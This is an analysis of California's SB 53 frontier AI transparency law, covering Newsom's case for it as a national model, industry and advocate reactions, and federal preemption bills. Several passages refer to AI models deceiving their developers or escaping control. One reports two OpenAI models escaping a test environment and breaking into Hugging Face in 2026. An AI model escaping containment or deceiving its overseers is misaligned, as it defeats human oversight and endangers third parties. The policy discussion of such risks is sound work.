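# Newsom's case for California's SB 53 as a model for national AI policy

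## What SB 53 requires and what Newsom said when he signed it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It requires the companies that train these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

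Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for AI policy outside California. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), a letter to the State Senate giving his reasons for signing, he wrote that California's lead in technology allowed it to provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), the press release that links to the letter, went further and called the law "a model for the nation to follow".

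### From the veto to a narrower bill

Exactly a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. That bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took at least 10^26 computing operations. According to an official analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have required developers to have a way to shut a dangerous model down and to use an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have supervised them. Penalties could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

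Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. It also ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

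On the day of the veto, Newsom recruited Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help with the missing study (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their group finished its report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which meant having companies publish what they know about their models' risks, protecting employees who report dangers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and collecting reports of harm after release.

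The experts supplied Newsom's most quoted line, that California could "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". They were describing what carefully targeted state policy might become, and could not have been judging SB 53, because its main provisions did not yet exist. But the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) was already offering the experts' work to policymakers "across the country" while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

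Wiener's new bill began in February 2025 as largely a whistleblower measure, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. After the experts reported, he rebuilt it around their recommendations, and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, welcomed the expanded version on 9 July. Legislators then narrowed the bill in early September. By the Assembly committee's account, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Adam Billen of Encode AI told a hearing, in a transcript published by CalMatters, that these changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. So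 Newsom's own staff had helped to settle the text he later called balanced. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The duties, and who has them

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's obligations fall on large frontier developers.

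SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

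A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and how it handles risks from models it runs only in-house. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The law sets no maximum level of risk and no test that a model must pass. A separate rule requires the company to comply with the framework it has published, so the law binds a company more tightly if its framework is demanding than if it is vague.

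Every frontier developer must also publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

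All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Only one category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

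The rest of the statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers employees, penalties and public computing. Frontier developers may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The term includes only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that misses the 15-day deadline breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

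CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers access to the kind of hardware big companies have. SB 53 only creates a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, and even that provision does not take effect unless the Legislature funds it.

Some published accounts misstate these provisions. Government Technology reported that the law covers companies with "more than $100 million invested in their model" as well as $500 million in revenue. SB 53 has no investment test; the figure resembles the training-cost threshold in SB 1047. A maximum penalty of $10 million was in the draft from before September, not in the law as signed. The Assembly committee's synopsis puts the catastrophic threshold at more than 50 deaths and omits serious injuries. The governor's press release calls the consortium CalCompute, but the statute gives that name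 to the cluster.

### The signing message as an argument

Newsom argues in his letter that other governments should use SB 53 as a model. He reasons that California is well placed to write rules for leading AI companies because it has produced more of them than any other region, that the federal government has no comprehensive framework, and that SB 53 balances innovation with public safety.

Two of these premises are factual, and both hold up. The industry is concentrated in California, which according to the press release is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies worldwide, a figure SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed to a Forbes list. Newsom had used the same figure in his veto message a year earlier, so it may have been out of date, but the exact count matters little because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all in the state. The federal gap was also real, since Congress had passed no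 general law on frontier models and the Biden administration's executive order on AI was no longer in force.

Whether hosting an industry makes a state the right author of its rules is a matter of judgement. Being close to the companies gives the state expertise and leverage, but also a large financial interest in keeping them happy. A sceptic could cite the same 32 companies as a reason to look for a blueprint elsewhere.

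Balance is a judgement as well, and the argument leans on it most heavily. Newsom's support for it is that SB 53 "builds on" the experts' report. In large part it does: the published frameworks, the incident reports and the whistleblower rules all have their counterparts there. The fit is poorer on outside checking, which the experts treated as half of "trust but verify" and which the September amendments reduced to a duty to disclose whether any took place. (Newsom later signed a separate bill on third-party assessments, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* reports.)

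SB 53 follows the experts' advice even less closely on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against sorting developers by company size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model, and they advised against using training compute alone. SB 53 uses compute alone to define frontier developers and company revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties. In the law's defence, the same experts accepted revenue exemptions meant to protect start-ups, one of the Legislature's stated aims. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

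In his veto message, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for regulating only the biggest models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He most likely accepted it because a badly placed threshold does less damage when it triggers paperwork than when it triggers a possible ban on release. That addresses his concern about curtailing innovation but not his concern about a false sense of security, which he did not raise again when he signed SB 53.

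Newsom said in the press release that "California has proven" that regulation and a thriving industry can coexist, and that "this legislation strikes that balance". On that day no company had yet published a framework or reported an incident under SB 53, so any proof had to come from California's other laws. The Office of Emergency Services is not required to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. Companies and advocates disagreed about the balance from the start.

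### What "model" could mean

Newsom's wording slides between several claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Newsom may have meant SB 53 as a text for Congress to copy. The phrase "a model for the nation" suggests this, as does the end of the letter, where he describes California as "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". On this reading, SB 53 succeeds if Congress adopts its thresholds and duties in a federal statute.

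Newsom may have meant SB 53 as an example for other states. The Future of Privacy Forum interpreted him this way in *California's SB 53*, although the letter mentions no other state. Before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature had passed a tougher frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, which other states could use as a model instead. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the RAISE Act gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

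SB 53 may be a national rule in practice, whatever other governments do, because the main developers have to obey it. Newsom hints at this when he writes that Californians, "and by extension, the nation", can have more confidence in frontier models. SiliconANGLE expected the law to have effects worldwide. Companies put their frameworks on their websites, where people in any state can read them. But incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to a California office and are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share the incident reports with the federal government but are not required to.

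The future of each kind of model depends on how far Congress preempts, or displaces, state law. If Congress sets a floor, or minimum standard, states may go beyond it, and SB 53 could remain in force even if it were stricter than the federal rule. If Congress sets a ceiling, states may not require more than the federal standard does. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Newsom's letter allows for national standards at least as protective as California's. SB 53 itself preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

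Even if Congress copies SB 53 word for word, it matters whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. A ceiling would make California's rules national but stop California from strengthening them.

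## Whether the law is balanced, as companies and advocates saw it

Newsom's case for copying SB 53 depends on the law being balanced, by which he meant that it protects the public while letting the AI industry thrive. Two features of the law support him. It requires disclosure and incident reports but no particular technical safeguards. Wiener calls it a transparency law and SB 1047 a liability law, according to the United States Studies Centre. SB 53's main duties also fall on very few companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

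### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 looks moderate partly because stronger proposals came before it. The table compares it with SB 1047 and with its own earlier drafts, using analyses by the Assembly committee, the San Francisco Public Press and the law firm ZwillGen.

| Subject | Stronger earlier text | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by a model | SB 1047: penalties if a model caused death, injury or property damage | No new liability for harm |
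| Shutdown | SB 1047: developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | SB 1047: every year. SB 53 in July 2025: every year from 2030 | None, though large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | SB 1047: within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | SB 53 in July 2025: reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
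| Redacted documents | SB 1047: the Attorney General could demand full copies | No power for the state to see what a company removes |
| Risks from internal use | SB 53 before the late amendments: companies publish their assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, asked Newsom in 2024 to veto SB 1047 because it held developers liable for uses they could not foresee. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that liability would stifle small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The experts Newsom had appointed hardly discussed liability. Senator Scott Wiener did not propose it again, and his office stressed in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 created none.

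It is much harder to say who removed the audits. The Assembly committee had added them in July to carry out the experts' advice on outside assessment, and set them to begin in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. They were gone by early September. The committee attributed the cuts as a whole to "opposition concerns" without saying which opponents had objected to what. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions, that Anthropic had given technical help, and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the outlet asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer".

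It is unclear who objected to SB 1047's shutdown requirement in particular, but Anthropic welcomed SB 53's omission of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had plagued the earlier bill.

### Companies and investors

Newsom was asking people to accept both the content of SB 53 and the idea that a state should set national policy. In 2025, the companies were much more willing to accept the content.

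Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last round of cuts, the first major developer to do so. It said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Its reservations were mostly that the bill was too weak. It feared that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and wanted companies to give more detail about their tests. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power legislators had just taken from the Attorney General.

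Anthropic accepted SB 53's content but saw California's leadership only as a stopgap. It preferred federal rules but expected AI to advance before Washington set them. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, repeated that preference on signing day in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. He praised California's "strong framework" but said that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations".

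OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had stated the company's position in a letter to Newsom on 11 August. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 by name. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and was working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could have satisfied California without doing anything new. Lehane used Newsom's language in writing of "a national model for states to follow", but his model was a state that defers to federal and international rules. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a warning about a patchwork of state laws.

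Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that, after the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". SiliconANGLE's report included OpenAI's caveat, "if implemented correctly". SB 53 gives Lehane a little of what he wanted, since the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, though not the EU code or voluntary agreements. OpenAI evidently found the law's content tolerable, but it never accepted that a state should set it.

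Meta called the law "a positive step" towards "balanced AI regulation". Its statement did not address whether states should lead on AI policy, but the company had launched a political fund in California that summer to support AI-friendly candidates, and the United States Studies Centre reports that Meta, too, warned of a patchwork of state laws. Google took no public position, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

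Andreessen Horowitz was more hostile. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but objected that SB 53 regulates how companies develop AI, which he thought could squeeze start-ups out. He was more concerned about precedent, telling Reuters, in remarks that Government Technology quoted, that the "biggest danger" was states taking the lead and leaving start-ups with 50 compliance regimes. Smaller companies have few duties under SB 53, so his worry about start-ups is a weak objection to that law alone, though a stronger one to 50 different laws.

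Trade groups opposed SB 53, but fewer of them than had opposed SB 1047. The Assembly committee listed nine business groups against SB 53 on 11 September 2025, whereas 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to the earlier bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

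Those three wrote a joint letter, and every objection the committee printed from it concerns the bill's content, not California's right to legislate. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and wanted 60 days to correct a violation. They also wanted developers to have no duties for models that outsiders had substantially modified. Quoting the governor's experts, they argued that the bill should cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size. That last change would have widened the law, which seems inconsistent with their complaints about its burden.

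CCIA and the Chamber of Progress later asked Newsom for a veto, Lima-Strong reported. After the signing, the Chamber of Progress complained of "sweeping restrictions", according to IAPP, and CCIA (2025) worried about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and another AI law on innovation. Some of the large AI companies belong to these groups, so a company could praise the law under its own name while its trade association opposed it. Transformer reported that most of the industry's lobbying took place in Wiener's office and not in public. The friendly statements of September 2025 therefore do not fully show what the companies wanted.

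### Advocates and critics

On 24 September 2025 Encode (2025) and 22 other groups, many of them concerned with children's safety, urged Newsom to sign SB 53. They compared AI with social media, where they said legislators had waited too long to act. They argued that disclosure rules and whistleblower protections would have exposed social media's harm to children sooner. They also considered it an advantage that the bill required transparency instead of technical standards.

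The comparison is weaker than it looks because SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. It would not protect an employee who reported that a chatbot was damaging teenagers' mental health.

The bill's three sponsors valued different things in it. Encode AI's Sunny Gandhi praised its flexibility. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, focused on CalCompute, which she called a public option for computing power. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project described transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy." He argued that nobody yet knows exactly what harm AI will do, so a first law should produce the information later laws will need. That is probably the best argument for a modest law, but it only works if the reporting rules capture the events legislators need to know about.

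The Future of Life Institute had supported the bill, but the institute's Alexandra Tsalidis preferred New York's bill on the theft of model weights. She told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be a "huge red flag" in itself, because it leaves the whole model insecure. The outlet also calculated that the maximum penalty came to $20,000 per life in an incident with 50 victims. That figure is misleading, since the penalty is for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, not for causing deaths.

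Transformer complained that without audits the law relied more on "trust" than on "verify", and that catching a company in breach would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but that the bill could still be worth passing.

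### What the companies' acceptance shows

Newsom could cite Anthropic's endorsement and Meta's compliment as signs that SB 53 is workable, but a sceptic could take them as signs that the law places almost no burden on these companies.

Even supporters of the law, Anthropic and Wiener's office, described it as close to existing practice. Anthropic said that leading developers already did much of what the bill required, and Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Transformer noted that most of the companies already published safety policies and reports on their models, though inconsistently, and that nearly all of them except Meta had signed the EU code. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said that the biggest developers believed their existing documents were "largely what is required", according to the Times of San Diego. If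 the developers were right, their acceptance of SB 53 is weak evidence that they could also have accepted audits or a 72-hour deadline.

The best reply is that SB 53 matters most when a company wants to weaken its safety commitments. A developer can drop a voluntary promise as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, and OpenAI had said that it might adjust its safety standards if rivals moved faster. Adam Billen of Encode AI argued that the law holds companies to promises they have already made, KnowTechie reported, and Anthropic made a similar argument. Under SB 53, a large developer that weakens its commitments must explain the change publicly or risk a penalty. Lily Li, founder of the firm Metaverse Law, told IAPP that consumers might also use the disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over deceptive practices. The law also created some new duties, such as reporting models that deceive their developers.

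Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, thought SB 53 might be the most that the Democrats' pro-industry and pro-regulation wings could agree on. That would make it a more politically realistic template than a stricter bill that could not pass.

Company conduct since January 2026 should help to decide between these readings. If SB 53 changes behaviour, companies should publish details they used to withhold, keep their commitments under competitive pressure, and report incidents they would once have kept quiet. If it requires little, the new documents should look much like the old ones. EU law also requires safety frameworks, which makes it harder to tell which law caused a change, but companies give those frameworks to officials privately, so new public detail would suggest that SB 53 was the cause.

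There is little evidence so far, and more of it favours the sceptics. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). But the company had had a public safety policy since 2023, so the plan is better evidence that Anthropic complied with the law than that the law changed its practices.

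In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had signed the coalition letter, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". A penalty in a case like this would be strong evidence that companies' published promises are now binding. The obstacle is that it remains legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes.

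In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Under SB 53, a company must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is hurt. Late amendments in 2025 had narrowed several categories of incident in this way, which helped make the law acceptable to industry but also meant that it did not require OpenAI to report a serious warning sign. OpenAI then tightened its security at what it called "great cost", and in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

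The state's figures may not show whether the law is balanced. Its first summary of incidents will be anonymous and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to tell from it which companies reported any.

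## Newsom against preemption, and the federal bills that borrow from SB 53

Newsom did not object to federal AI rules when he signed SB 53. He wrote in his signing message that if Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections, further action would be needed to align the two so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the Legislature to watch for such standards and to keep SB 53's "high bar" when aligning the law with them.

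This condition concerns how strict the federal rules are, so a federal law at least as strict as SB 53 could meet it and still bar states from going further. But Newsom was describing a choice for California to make, and preemption would take that choice away.

### How SB 53 treats federal and local rules

SB 53 already lets developers follow federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's in some cases. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's, according to the statute's text in AGORA. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California will treat it as compliant as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the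 federal rule stops being strict enough.

The federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could end up suing a company over a missing report that would have gone only to the federal government. The route also covers only incidents, so developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on new models under state law.

SB 53 is much less accommodating to cities and counties. It overrides their recent rules on catastrophic risk, even stricter ones, so San Francisco, for example, can't require more than the state does in this area.

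SB 53 itself overrides local rules on the same subject, which makes it hard for Newsom to argue that preemption is wrong in principle. He could answer that cities get their powers from the state, whereas states do not get theirs from Congress. He could also say that Californians got a statewide law in place of the local rules they lost. But that second argument would equally justify a federal law that displaced SB 53, as long as the federal law covered the subject at least as well.

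### The moratorium and Trump's order

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI, but spared laws that made AI easier to adopt. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

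Newsom accused congressional Republicans of endangering California's laws, the news site IVN reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan led state legislators in a letter of protest and promised that legislators would not "tank" an industry so important to California. The moratorium's opponents argued that states had to protect people because there was no federal AI law. That argument was good in 2025, but it would be much weaker once Congress proposed serious rules of its own.

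President Trump took up preemption after the Senate vote. In November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

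The same day, Newsom replied that Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, "aren't making policy — they're running a con". His office's statement, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, accused Trump of enriching himself and his associates. It also argued, closer to the signing message, that Republicans had failed to pass even basic consumer protections for AI, so federal control would mean no safeguards at all.

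An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order had little immediate effect on SB 53. Bullock described the law in mid-2026 as having been in effect for just over five months. The order did not deter other states either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reported that Newsom issued his own AI order that spring and again contrasted California with Washington, where he said officials were making policy "in the shadow of misuse".

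### What New York and Illinois took from SB 53

New York and Illinois passed laws that share much of SB 53's text. Bullock calls their transparency provisions substantially identical to SB 53's, and all three states require safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers must also keep information about their ownership and business on file with the state, and the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. The final law is milder than the bill the legislature first passed, with a maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation, down from $30 million.

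Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum. It also requires the independent audits that California's legislators cut from SB 53. Bullock doubts the audits will work well, because the companies choose and pay their own auditors and the law gives no state agency explicit power to set detailed standards. He expects auditors to compete to be the least trouble to their clients.

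This is the best evidence that SB 53 has served as an example for other states, though both added to it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states had mostly rejected the strictest proposals and passed modest ones close to industry practice. It suggested that these laws could be a blueprint for a federal law that preempts state laws, a use Newsom did not intend.

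### The case for one federal rule

Newsom attacked Trump's motives but didn't answer the better arguments for preemption. The most common is that companies cannot be expected to follow 50 sets of rules. So far the frontier laws mostly differ without conflicting. For example, a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. But it still has to track several definitions and file with several agencies, and each new state law adds to the work.

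The argument from interstate commerce is stronger. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates a product for the whole country. Newsom treated this national reach as a benefit when he wrote that SB 53 would give the nation more confidence in frontier models, but people in Texas or Ohio can't vote in California's elections.

Bullock adds that only the federal government has the expertise and legal authority for the harder tasks. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock argues that, whether or not this was wise, officials were improvising with powers Congress had not designed for AI.

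Supporters of preemption also warn about China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said a patchwork of state laws could lead Americans to "regulate ourselves into falling behind", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53 is a poor example of that danger because it requires so little. Bullock notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework. The worry is more plausible as a prediction about what 50 legislatures might do next.

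### The Great American AI Act as a test of Newsom's position

Some opponents of preemption did not want Congress to copy SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should require reasonable safeguards, not just disclosure, and let agencies set and update standards. The group preferred the original RAISE bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

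On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that met part of this demand. Their Great American AI Act would impose duties like SB 53's nationwide, in places using almost the same words. It would also require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization, an outside body licensed to check their safety practices. In return, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

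The table applies Newsom's "maintain or exceed" test to the draft, using the comparisons by Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Subject | SB 53 | June 2026 draft | Against SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | No minimum quality | Commerce Department may set a minimum | Stronger |
| Outside checks | Companies describe any they use | Licensed body reviews large developers every six months | Stronger |
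| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The same | Equal |
| Reportable incidents | Most require death or injury; includes models that deceive their developers | No harm required; leaves out deception | Mixed |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, counted daily | Unclear |
| Employees | Protects reports of serious danger, even if no law is broken | Protects only reports of breaches of federal law | Weaker |
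| Developers covered | Any revenue | Revenue above $50 million | Weaker |

Counting penalties by the day raises the total for a long violation, but the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may also cap what a company pays for several violations on one day. Bullock points out that a developer might not have to do anything when an auditor finds its precautions inadequate. He reports that Trahan's office was open to fixing this and the whistleblower section.

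The draft's duties come close to passing Newsom's test and would probably pass with better protection for employees. State attorneys general could also help enforce the draft. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, described the result as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers" and said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The preemption clause is harder to defend. It would void any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the wording quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. If so, the draft would almost certainly displace California's law on disclosing training data and parts of a Texas law against AI-generated child abuse material.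 It might also displace rules on children's chatbots that companies can meet only by changing how they train a model. The draft has no equivalent for most of these state protections.

Newsom appears to have made no public statement about the draft. His signing message would support its frontier-safety provisions, but his complaint about the 2025 moratorium would apply to the other California laws the draft puts at risk. He would also have to decide how much he values California's freedom to improve SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the draft would have prevented the Legislature from doing.

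A hypothetical case shows the effect of that freedom. Suppose a developer discovers that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt, though the danger has passed. It has 15 days to report under federal law, but only 72 hours under New York's.

If the federal law is a floor, both deadlines apply. The developer must report to New York by noon on 4 March and to the federal agency by 16 March. It can obey both laws, but it has to investigate faster and file an extra report. If the federal law is a ceiling, New York cannot enforce its deadline and the developer can wait until 16 March.

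A federal ceiling would make no difference to California at first, because the state's own deadline is already 15 days. But if California later wanted to shorten that to 72 hours, it would need Congress to agree.

Critics focused on this point. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, which is close to Newsom's test. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous" and said large technology companies were celebrating it, though NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort but disliked the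 "aggressive auditing regime".

The three-year limit is a real concession, since it would force Congress to revisit the question. But Roll Call reported that the powers of the federal agency in charge would expire at the same time. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written, because the most important state laws might be those that legislatures would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. He would have accepted simply replacing state frontier laws with federal ones.

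### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved towards that swap in July 2026, when they introduced the frontier-safety part of their draft as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, but defines a reportable incident more broadly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the bill restores the category for models that deceive their developers.

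The change would close the gap that OpenAI's models exposed that month when they broke into Hugging Face. Houchin, a co-sponsor, alluded to a model that had just escaped its developer's test environment and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

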